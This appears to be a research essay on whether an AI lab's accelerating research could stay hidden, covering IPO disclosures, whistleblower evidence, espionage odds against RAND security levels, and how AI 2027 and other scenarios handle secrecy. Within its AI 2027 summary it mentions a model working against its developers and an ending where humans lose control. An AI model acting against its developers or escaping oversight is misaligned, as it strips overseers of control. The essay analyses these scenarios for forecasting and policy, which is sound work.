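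Those comparisons are now out of date. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand before the sale, which brings its total to about $212 billion, roughly twice the top of the post's main range.

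Most of the money is already earmarked. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion over the next two decades, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, an average of $45 billion a year. Even so, more than $200 billion would cover over four years of payments at that average rate with no sales, though the actual payments may vary much more from year to year. The need to impress investors is a good reason to doubt that a company could stay secretive for years, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could do so for six months, because the company might not need to raise any money in that time.

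A company could also earn money without showing the public its best models. It could sell weaker ones, as the post suggests, or use the strongest in an industry that pays very well for intellectual work, such as quantitative finance. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats internal use as one of four markets for AI companies and warns that it "may hinder transparency". CNAS wants the law to require companies to tell the government about certain severe risks, especially from models they use internally.

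### What a stock market listing reveals

Anthropic's listing made a lot of financial information public. In September, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) found just over $180 billion of compute commitments in the company's announcements. The October prospectus left the total blank, though Mowshowitz put it at roughly $800 billion after reading the filing. An amendment a week later gave the total as about $895 billion. Some of the contracts may have been new, but anyone who had relied on the announcements would have badly underestimated the company's plans. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* also describes a reported financing deal of about $35.5 billion, designed to keep the debt off the balance sheet, that might otherwise have stayed obscure.

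In the amendment, Anthropic also warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo reports. In August it had said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. The listing gave the public a fairly direct sign of a possible takeoff, apparently before the company thought it had crossed its own threshold.

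The warning was easy to overlook, though, because it appeared among risk factors that already filled 94 pages in the October version (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). Companies have legal reasons to list almost anything that might go wrong, so a reader can't easily tell whether such a sentence is a forecast or a precaution. The Securities and Exchange Commission has not passed judgment on the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy either, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

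Investors may also find out late. Almost five months passed between Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus and the public version. In that time, a developer working at ten times the ordinary pace would make about four years of ordinary progress. Now that Anthropic is listed, it has to publish accounts every quarter and announce certain events within days, but American rules don't specifically require it to announce that its research has sped up. OpenAI isn't expected to list until next year, so it doesn't have these duties yet.

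Investors who became suspicious would have little power to demand more disclosure. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so ordinary shareholders couldn't outvote them.

### What a whistleblower would have to prove

The post describes a scenario in which an AI researcher announces online that the intelligence explosion has started. If the researcher's evidence is that AI can now massively speed up research, the author expects people to dismiss it as hype, because they have heard so many exaggerated claims. People might take a report that the AI had caused real harm more seriously.

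Even an official announcement can raise this kind of doubt. When Anthropic described its faster research in June and called for a pause, Fortune noted that the company was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. A sceptic could dismiss the figures as a sales pitch without examining them. Fake leaks would also make a true one harder to believe, as a commenter on the post observes, and it wouldn't matter much whether they came from a company or from people posting for fun.

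Another comment lists evidence that might convince people: the results of the models' research, logs of a model doing research by itself, a large volume of internal correspondence, or the internal papers behind a breakthrough. The author became somewhat more optimistic about whistleblowers in response. The author suggests that potential whistleblowers should decide in advance what they would need to see before speaking out, whom they would contact and what evidence that person would find compelling.

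The most convincing documents, such as research logs and internal papers, may also be the most dangerous to publish, because they could contain the algorithmic secrets that rivals need to catch up. An employee who feared a race might therefore show them only to an official. Emails reveal less about the methods but are easier to forge. A solution to an open mathematical problem is hard to fake and might reveal very little about the methods.

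But a solution like that would prove only that the company had a very capable model. To show that progress had accelerated, a whistleblower would need dated test results for several internal models. To show why, they would also need some record of how much of the research AI had done. If the company had limited the project to a small team, most employees would have neither.

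## What spies can learn or steal

A rival's spies could learn that a developer is ahead, or steal the algorithmic secrets that put it there or the weights of its best model. Once the rival knows the size of the lead, the lead is no longer hidden from it, even if the secrets and weights stay safe. An employee who would never contact a journalist might still talk to a foreign government, and a spy has to convince only that government.

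### A sentence, half a page or terabytes

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, estimates how much data a thief would need. He considers the most important 10 KB of text from a month of research and counts a company as insecure if a thief can get a tenth of it. That is 1 KB, or roughly 170 words. To steal the weights, a thief would have to move about 2 TB a month, which is two billion times as much. (Dean's text puts the ratio at around a million, which doesn't match his own figures.)

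| What the spy delivers | Approximate size | What the rival can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that a developer is ahead | A sentence or two | Change its plans |
| Algorithmic secrets | 1 KB a month | Build better models, if it has the chips, data and engineers |
| Model weights | 2 TB a month | Run the model, if it has the chips |

A company can watch for large data transfers. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, so copying a multi-terabyte file of weights would take longer and be easier to notice. These limits don't stop employees from sharing what they remember, and Dean thinks around 1,000 employees at a leading American company could probably reproduce its algorithmic secrets from memory.

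Even more people could report that their employer is ahead. They would need to have used the internal model or heard colleagues talk about it, but they wouldn't have to understand how it works. They could also report roughly how fast the employer's models are improving, for example by giving the best internal score on the same test in June and again in August.

But this kind of report is also the easiest to fake. A government can run stolen weights and test a stolen training method, but it can't easily test a claim that a rival's research has become five times faster. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, warns that AI makes it much easier for a paid source to invent plausible reports and supporting documents. Mulligan also worries that intelligence officers without training in AI may hear something valuable and not recognize it.

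*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a better training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made language models much better at following instructions. A rival that had learned of it before publication could have improved all of its own models.

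In a fast takeoff, weights and secrets both go out of date quickly. In the earlier example of two developers with equal compute, the leader runs at ten times the ordinary pace and is 60 months ahead by month six. If the rival spent two months stealing the leader's month-four model and putting it to use, it would cut the month-six gap to 20 months but still be far behind.

Knowledge of the leader's pace stays useful for longer. If a rival learns in month four that the leader's progress has become ten times faster, it can still use that in month six to estimate how much further the leader has advanced.

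### RAND's five levels

The usual scale for AI security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. The scale has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
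| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

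The most capable states can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the largest kind. RAND also defines SL5 more cautiously than the other levels. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, while an SL4 system "can likely" stop most standard ones.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, so a state could probably break in with an ordinary effort. This is close to Dean's forecast that American companies would move to level 3 in 2026. He put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for weights at the end of 2024, and Google perhaps at level 3.

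Even SL3 may overstate Anthropic's security. In its February 2026 risk report, the company excluded state attackers and "sophisticated insiders" from what its protections were meant to stop. It defines these insiders as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, including senior researchers. Some of Anthropic's controls go beyond SL3, but an attacker needs only one weak point.

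Algorithmic secrets are probably less secure than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its algorithmic secrets are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues created a parallel set of five security levels for these secrets after a workshop and interviews with 20 experts. The experts ranked the most important threat as human intelligence, meaning information gathered from people, which includes what employees unintentionally reveal in casual conversation.

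The main defense is to divide the secrets so that few people know all of them. At level 4, a planted employee should be able to reach only one area of research. Level 5 could mean isolated buildings, on-site living quarters and limits on travel. Researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, so these rules would slow them down a lot.

None of the security levels is designed to hide a company's lead. A company could meet SL5 for its weights even if hundreds of its employees knew that its newest model had transformed their work.

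### The chance of at least one spy

Dean also estimates how many insiders work for the other side. He counts employees with authorized access to more than a tenth of the most valuable research information from the past month. He considers an employee compromised if they actively pass on sensitive information, as a spy or under coercion. He assumes that 0.5% of this group at the leading American company are compromised at first, and that the share rises to 1% in 2026.

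If p is the share of compromised employees and n is the number with access, the chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The table includes a rate of 0.1%, in case Dean's figure is five times too high.

| People with access | At 0.1% | At 0.5% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | More than 99.9% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% | 39% |

At Dean's rates, a rival state would almost certainly have a source among 1,000 people. Among 50, it probably wouldn't.

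The formula assumes that each person is compromised independently and with the same probability, which isn't always true. A spy may recruit friends or relatives, for example. If compromised employees always came in pairs, the chance that a group of 200 includes at least one would fall from 63% to 39% at the 0.5% rate, although the expected number would be the same.

The rate may also depend on the size of the group. A foreign agency that wanted a source among 50 people could concentrate on them. If the rate rose from 0.5% to 2% as a result, the chance of at least one spy would be about 64%, almost the same as for 200 people at the original rate. Closer vetting would lower the rate. Dean assumes that the two effects roughly cancel, but he has no data on this.

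Dean bases the 0.5% on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. He says the rate roughly matches the number of spies among the project's 1,000 most important employees, which would mean five spies, but he doesn't give a source. Historians have identified four Soviet spies at the Los Alamos laboratory (Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer) and a fifth, George Koval, at other sites.

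So five is about right as a count of known spies, but they weren't all among the 1,000 most important people. Greenglass, for example, was a machinist. But historians may have missed some spies, since they identified Seborer only in 2019. One wartime project is also weak evidence for the rate at a private company 80 years later. The 0.5% is a plausible guess that could easily be several times too high or too low.

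### What past spies delivered

In 1941, Soviet intelligence received reports of British research on an atomic bomb, before the Manhattan Project had formally begun. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin about it. Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, a month before the first American test. The Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949.

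The Soviet Union therefore knew about the project roughly four years before it had the detailed design, and it had the design four years before it had a working bomb. It still had to produce the plutonium. A rival with stolen AI methods but too few chips would have a similar problem, though it might be able to rent or smuggle some chips.

AI researchers may also have motives like Hall's. He later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. Mulligan thinks that many people who work on AI are conflicted about its dangers, and that some would care more about them than about which country wins. A researcher who thought one company was becoming too powerful could decide, as Hall did, to share secrets with someone else.

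The best-documented case at an AI company involves Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. US prosecutors charged him in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets while he was secretly involved with two Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. The files were about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers, not model weights. According to the indictment, he began copying them in May 2022, about a year and a half before Google found out.

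In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of the company's technology. The public learned of it from press reports more than a year later. This case is weak evidence of how often such thefts succeed, because the public record includes only thefts that somebody discovered and disclosed.

A lapse at Anthropic in April 2026 was less serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors used models without permission and had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned about the access from an outside tip and cut it off within 90 minutes. Someone with two weeks' access to a secret model could learn a great deal about its capabilities without stealing it.

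The largest campaigns reported in 2026 used distillation, which copies a model's answers rather than its weights. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that Google saw more distillation attempts in the last quarter of 2025, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now work together to block them.

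These are accusations by competitors. Even if they are true, a rival could narrow the gap to Claude's public versions this way without learning that Anthropic had something better.

### Progress that outsiders missed

Spies told the Soviet Union about the American bomb, but the United States badly misjudged when the Soviets would test their own. In July 1949, the CIA thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, but it took place the following month.

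The surprise over DeepSeek was different because much of the information was public. The Chinese company previewed a reasoning model in November 2024. In December, it published a technical report on V3, the model on which it built R1. Yet R1's release in January 2025 shocked American investors and politicians. On January 27, Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion, and President Trump described the model as a wake-up call for American industry.

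Part of the shock came from DeepSeek's report that the computing for V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, which many people took for the cost of the whole project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the figure left out earlier research and experiments, and they cite an estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The episode shows that investors and politicians can overlook progress that a company has described in public. We can't tell from it what the intelligence agencies knew, since an agency that had seen R1 coming would have had little reason to announce it.

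In June 2026, Axios reported that China and Japan had closed in on the best American models faster than intelligence agencies had expected. In the same week, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away.

Axios doesn't give the agencies' earlier forecasts, so the size of the error is unclear. The Japanese example is also weak. Fugu Ultra, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, switches between publicly available models, many of them American, so its scores are little evidence that Japan could build such models itself. The Chinese example is stronger because Artificial Analysis placed the open-weight model GLM-5.2 alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at about a fifth of the running cost.

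These agencies have large budgets and legal powers that no company has, yet they seem to have misjudged progress that was partly visible in released models. They would presumably do worse with models a rival kept private. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios it was quite possible that Chinese developers had very good models in private.

### American and Chinese exposure

Dean expects the United States and China to have spies in each other's leading AI companies. By his figures, the leading American company had about 1,000 people with privileged access in 2024 and would have about 2,000 in 2026, while the number at the leading Chinese company would grow from 200 to about 1,000. If 1% of them were compromised, that would be about 20 people at the American company and ten at the Chinese one in 2026. He also polled security professionals at workshops, and their answers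 gave some indication that American companies were more likely to have foreign spies.

China can learn much about American companies from permits, risk reports and stock market filings, without using spies. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that China's hackers could also learn more about unreleased American models than the US government knows.

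Chinese AI companies have often published their weights and methods, which gave foreign spies less to steal. For the same reason, Dean expected them to do little to protect their algorithmic secrets. Some are now starting to keep their best models private, which gives the United States more reason to spy on them, and their security may not have improved to match.

But it is hard to run human sources in China. Mulligan describes how AI can search camera footage and records of people's movements for signs of espionage, which used to take large teams. He expects this to make an intelligence officer's job harder everywhere, and a state that already watches its citizens closely has a head start. But being ahead in AI could give American agencies better hacking tools. A Chinese lead would probably be harder for the American government to discover than an American lead would be for China, although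 neither government publishes anything that would settle the question.

### Fewer insiders, stronger hackers

If AI systems did most of the research, a company could cut the number of people who know its secrets. Dean expects the leading American company to reduce the number of people with privileged access from about 2,000 to 200 in 2027, and to around 100 by the end of that year. If each person had a 0.5% chance of being a spy, the chance of at least one spy would fall from almost 100% to 63% and then 39%. He still expects one Chinese source to keep access until August 2027, when the company cuts the group from 200 people to 100.

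But a smaller team can't stop hackers, and AI is making them more capable. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The essay also reports that the average time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours.

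RAND measures attackers by their people, time and money, and AI can do the work of many of those people. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that two people, whom Anthropic described as undergraduates in Hunan, China, ran groups of AI agents against about fifty organisations and obtained citizens' records from one Southeast Asian government agency. A leading AI company is a much harder target, but a state agency with 100 professionals and the same kind of AI help could perhaps mount an operation well above SL4 on RAND's scale.

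AI agents that do research are a security risk too. A company that replaced 2,000 employees with 50 people and a million AI agents would have far fewer humans to vet, but the agents would need access to much of its research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools might show employees information they aren't allowed to see. The agents can also help with defense. Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, with AI systems searching them for suspicious behavior by people and other AI systems.

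Stronger security may not arrive in time. Anthropic's current policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company's own deadline for a major hardening of its systems is July 2027, but it thinks its AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. In May 2026, it doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

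SL5 is further off. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach it, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that the buildings and staff vetting needed to protect algorithmic secrets at that level could take years to put in place. In Dean's forecast, the leading American company does not protect its secrets at SL5 until 2028, after AI systems have taken over most of its research.

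## What published takeoff scenarios assume about secrecy

Dean's estimates of spies and security levels were background research for a longer scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean is one of his four co-authors.

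To write a story in this much detail, the authors had to decide who learns of each model, when and how. Readers can compare those decisions with actual events, though a story can't show that a lead would stay hidden.

### Who knows what in *AI 2027*

OpenBrain sells its best model in 2026 and then starts to keep its best models to itself.

| Model | First used at OpenBrain | US officials | China | Public |
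|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Assured that it is safe | Considers stealing the weights, but waits | Release in early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | A few dozen know at once; wider briefing in February | Spies know at once; theft of the weights in February | No release |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Briefing on an early version by May | A spy passes on its design | Weaker version in July |
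| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Briefing on its risks in October | A spy passes on the plans before the model exists | Leak in October |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain says it is withholding Agent-2 because the model is dangerous, but mainly it wants to use the model for research. About 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do. The models are best at AI research, and OpenBrain keeps that ability in-house, so the public's understanding of what AI can do grows increasingly outdated.

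American allies know little more than the public. OpenBrain has agreed to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it defines deployment as release outside the company, so the agreement doesn't cover Agent-3. In August, the White House gives its closest allies limited access to some copies. The allies are furious in October when they realise they have been looking at obsolete models.

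Competition ends part of the secrecy. In July, OpenBrain's American rivals release models that come close to what it had in January. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3, and announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any cognitive work. The public can now see that OpenBrain is ahead, though people disagree about what that means. They first hear of Agent-4 when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* an internal memo, which focuses on the risk that the model is working against its developers rather than on the pace of research.

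### How fast OpenBrain moves

Kokotajlo and colleagues give a multiplier for the speed of algorithmic progress at each stage. They attribute about half of ordinary AI progress to algorithms and half to compute, which keeps growing at its usual rate. A multiplier of m therefore makes overall progress about (m + 1) / 2 times as fast.

| Date | Multiplier for algorithms | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
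| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 times ordinary |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5.5 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 13 |
| September 2027 | 50 | 25.5 |

If each multiplier applies until the next one starts, OpenBrain makes 61 months of ordinary progress in the first nine months of 2027. That is faster than in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, which produces about four years of progress in a year when every input is set to its median. *AI 2027* says that the developments it describes for 2027 could plausibly take up to five times as long, or happen up to five times as fast.

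OpenBrain also changes how it uses its compute. Running AI assistants becomes a separate category, which it was not in the scenario's breakdown for 2024. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% for experiments. Instead of starting new giant training runs, it keeps improving its existing model almost continuously. An inspector who looked only for giant training runs might therefore find fewer of them just as progress sped up. Nobody in the story discovers the takeoff from satellite images or power data.

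### What changes if the spies fail

In "AI 2027", China never loses track of OpenBrain. China is about six months behind in mid-2026, and the stolen Agent-2 weights give it an AI researcher much better than its own. By August 2027 it is two months behind, and AI makes its research 10 times faster, the same speedup OpenBrain had in June. Two months is still a large gap, because in July and August OpenBrain makes what would ordinarily be 18.5 months of progress.

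Suppose instead that every Chinese spy and hacker failed. China starts 2027 six months of ordinary progress behind, gets a multiplier of 1.5 from its own models, and later goes through the same stages as OpenBrain. At an overall pace of 1.25, it takes 4.8 months to reach OpenBrain's January 1 level and stays that far behind. At the end of August, this delay amounts to 28.5 months of ordinary progress, compared with 18.5 if the theft succeeds. The true gap would probably be larger, because China has about half as much compute as OpenBrain.

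So the theft shortens the lead by about a third, but the lead is still large. The spies make a much bigger difference to what China knows. Without them, until Agent-3-mini came out in July 2027, China would have to judge OpenBrain by the models it sold in 2026. OpenBrain makes 17 months of ordinary progress in the first half of 2027, and China would see almost none of it. If OpenBrain also held back Agent-3-mini, the first public evidence might be the October leak, after 61 months of progress.

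Because *AI 2027* assumes that Chinese spies are in place, the lead in its scenario is hidden from voters, allies and most of the US government, but barely from China. It would be hidden from China too only if Chinese espionage failed.

The theft also affects American decisions, because OpenBrain notices it and officials then know which model China has. In October, a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The main argument for continuing is that China is only two months behind. The scenario has two endings, one for each way the 6–4 vote could go. In one, OpenBrain carries on and humans lose control. In the other, it switches to a safer model that speeds up research 20-fold instead of 70-fold, and the government gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' compute to protect the lead.

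If China were five months behind, a pause would be less risky for the United States, but the committee would have to know the gap was that large. Its figure of two months is surprisingly precise, given that estimates of a single Chinese model's lag this spring ranged from two to eight months.

### Other scenarios with spies

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made a similar assumption in "Situational Awareness", a series of essays from June 2024. He expected automated researchers to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He also thought security at American companies was so weak that China would get the key algorithmic secrets within a year or two. He thought better security could turn a two-month lead into a two-year one, and only the longer lead would leave much time for safety work. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to be running its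 own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, so officials wouldn't remain uninformed for long.

The AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which Kokotajlo published in April 2025, explains why a company might tell the White House but not the public. Its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a forced shutdown. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, whereas one who had already agreed to keep it secret would see the whistleblower as a traitor. The essay compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose leaders kept it secret from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to keep it secret from the Soviet Union.

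Kokotajlo used to think that openness would make the race worse. He now wants companies to publish their best internal test scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers access to the models they use internally. He thinks this would do little harm because China will know what is happening anyway. That assumes Chinese espionage succeeds. If it failed, the published scores could give China its first reliable measure of the American lead. Publication might still be worth that risk for the sake of safety and democratic control.

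The three works' agreement that Chinese spies would succeed is closer to one judgment than to three independent ones. Kokotajlo wrote the essay and co-wrote *AI 2027*, which links to Aschenbrenner's chapter on security when it introduces the spies.

### Scenarios without a successful theft

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether automated research leads to rapid growth in capability, and in whether one actor or several control advanced AI. In the second ending of "Plateau", a scenario in which progress mostly stalls, a company called FrontierAI makes a breakthrough in AI agents in 2027. Rivals hire its researchers and learn the algorithmic secrets, and an open-weight developer matches the new system four months later. FrontierAI's lead is public, but policymakers mistake the breakthrough for an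 isolated success.

FrontierAI's rivals acquire its knowledge by hiring its researchers, much as China uses spies to acquire OpenBrain's in *AI 2027*. Hiring works because progress is slow enough that what researchers remember is still useful after they change jobs. In a takeoff as fast as OpenBrain's, a researcher who took two months to move would miss what would ordinarily be years of progress.

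The most relevant scenario of 2026 is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July. It is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Lawfare describes the two countries as adopting "tremendous transparency around AI research". Under such an agreement, a hidden lead would have to come from a state that broke it.

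In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in 2029. The world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research, so the project has about one two-hundredth of the compute used for research elsewhere. The scenario deliberately assumes that algorithmic progress is slow and that most of the improvement comes from more chips, because a covert project can copy algorithms much more easily than it can get chips.

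The covert project falls behind only because the agreement also restricts research. The project would have less than half as many H100-equivalents as Colossus 2 has now. A treaty that covered only chips would protect much less well, because better algorithms would let the project do more with the same chips each year.

| Scenario | Size of the lead | Length of the takeoff | Who finds out, and how | How late |
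|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Two to three months over China | About nine months from the first superhuman coder to superintelligence | China through spies; some officials through briefings; the public through a product and a leak | China almost at once; the public after one to six months |
| *AI 2027* if the spies fail (calculation above) | About five months over China | The same for OpenBrain | China and the public through a product | About six months |
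| "Situational Awareness" | Two months to two years, depending on security | About a year or less | China through theft; the US government as it takes control | Little delay for either |
| *Training AGI in Secret* | Not given | Not given | The White House from the company; China through spies | Three to nine months for the public, longer once AGI exists |
| "Plateau", second ending | Four months | No takeoff | Rivals by hiring researchers | Within four months |
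| *AI 2040*, covert project | None; the project falls behind | Superintelligence delayed to 2040 | Other states through chip records and open research | Depends on inspections |

### What has come true by December 2026

The compute forecasts have held up best. *AI 2027* gave OpenBrain 2 gigawatts of data centers in late 2025, and OpenAI had 1.9. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster to have about a million H100-equivalents around 2026, and Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million.

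*AI 2027* also predicted that the leading company would earn $35 billion in 2026 and spend $40 billion on compute. Anthropic earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of the year and spent about $19 billion on compute. A company that earns this much per dollar of compute gives up more revenue when it withholds a model, so secrecy may be more expensive than the scenario assumed.

The early progress multipliers look about right too. In the scenario, OpenBrain's newest version of Agent-1 can double the pace of algorithmic progress by January 2027, which makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast. METR's figures for Anthropic in October imply that AI made overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, though with a wide margin of error. Scott Alexander, a co-author, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the scenario also predicted the rapid spread of coding agents in early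 2026.

But the takeoff will probably come later than in the story, if it comes at all. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that if the trend kept speeding up, AI might be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability, by March 2027. On METR's November trend, time horizons would reach only about 58 hours by then, and at 50% reliability. The group has also changed its forecasts, and *AI 2040* has superintelligence arriving in 2030 without government action.

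The scenario puts China six months behind in mid-2026, which is close to most measurements. Its prediction that China would centralise AI research appears to have been wrong. In the scenario, China starts to pool its companies' research in mid-2026 and prepares a site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant with enough power for the world's largest cluster. But Moonshot and DeepSeek are still separate companies, and Epoch AI's search of China's main data center hubs found no site much larger than Huawei's at Horinger, which is far smaller than Colossus 2. China could have hidden a bigger project, but nothing public suggests that it has.

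The scenario was right that a company would withhold a model because of its dangers, and this happened earlier than in the story, with Mythos Preview. But the secrecy has so far been much weaker than OpenBrain's. Kokotajlo's estimate of three to nine months between a new capability and its announcement was reasonable for earlier models, but the delays with known dates in 2026 were one to two months.

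Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* predicts that companies will release few new models in the middle of an intelligence explosion, because they would rather spend the resources on research. This year's quick releases don't refute that, since no company has fully automated its research. But the most worrying version of the scenario depends on a company going a long time without releasing a model, and with releases coming this quickly, there is no example of that yet.

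*AI 2027* correctly identified the gap between testing models for release and overseeing their use inside a company. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI let British and American government testers examine GPT-5.5 before deployment, but the British institute couldn't properly verify the model's final safeguards. The American framework adopted in June also mainly covers planned releases. In Hashim's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the policy analyst Dave Kasten calls the framework's 30-day review a reasonable compromise but says the bigger question is how much the government can see inside the companies.

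The scenario's assumption that several dozen officials would know a secret model's full capabilities looks optimistic, since the America First Policy Institute finds that the government often knows no more than other outsiders. Officials could have learned more in private briefings that left no public record. The government also acted more forcefully in 2026 than the scenario predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain gets a defense contract that year and additional security requirements in early 2027. In reality, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models. Alexander's claim that the scenario more or less predicted the dispute over one of them, Fable, seems generous.

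"Plateau" has been the least accurate. In it, AI progress flattens by late 2026 while investment dries up. METR instead finds rapid improvement, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November.

The assumption about espionage matters most for a hidden lead and is the hardest to check. There is no public record of China stealing an American frontier model's weights, but in the scenario that doesn't happen until February 2027, so the lack of a record doesn't count against it. Thefts of algorithmic secrets might never become public. China is currently only four to eight months behind, which could be due to spying, distillation, its own research or some mixture.

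## Whether a warning would come in time and be believed

Even if spies, a leak or a risk report revealed a rival's takeoff, a government would still have to interpret the news, believe it and act on it. The warning time it has for this runs from the first reliable sign of the takeoff to the point at which a response would come too late.

### From a sign to a response

Someone first has to collect evidence, for example by photographing a site or meeting a source. Analysts then have to work out what it means, and officials in several agencies have to agree that the analysts are probably right. Finally, a leader has to choose a response.

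Two Cold War cases suggest how long it takes to detect a threat and respond. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. An American plane collected radioactive debris five days later, and a panel of experts confirmed on September 19 that it came from a bomb. President Truman told the public that week, but he didn't announce that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb until January 31, five months after the test. The government responded much faster in 1962. A spy plane photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba on October 14, and President Kennedy announced a naval blockade eight days later. But the first missiles had reached the island in early September, about five weeks before they were photographed.

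A takeoff might not produce evidence as clear as fallout or missiles, so analyzing it and agreeing on what it means could take longer. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, written for the Hoover Institution, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) review past surprises and find failures at every step. Russia disguised its preparations for the 2022 invasion of Ukraine as exercises. Before the September 11 attacks, legal and cultural barriers kept American agencies from sharing information in time. In 1968, American analysts saw a Communist buildup in Vietnam but didn't expect a major attack during the Tet holiday. Before COVID-19, leaders were busy with current events and paid little attention to the many warnings of a pandemic.

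American intelligence may be especially weak at the first step. The Washington Times (2025) reports that CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agencies had historically not monitored technological and economic targets well enough. But collection isn't always the problem. Signs of DeepSeek's progress were public, as The Cipher Brief points out, yet senior officials were still surprised.

The durations below are rough assumptions. The fast case needs a well-placed source and officials who already know what they would do. The middle case allows six weeks for collection, which is less than the ten-week gap between satellite images at Huawei's Horinger site. In the slow case, each step takes three months.

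| Step | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
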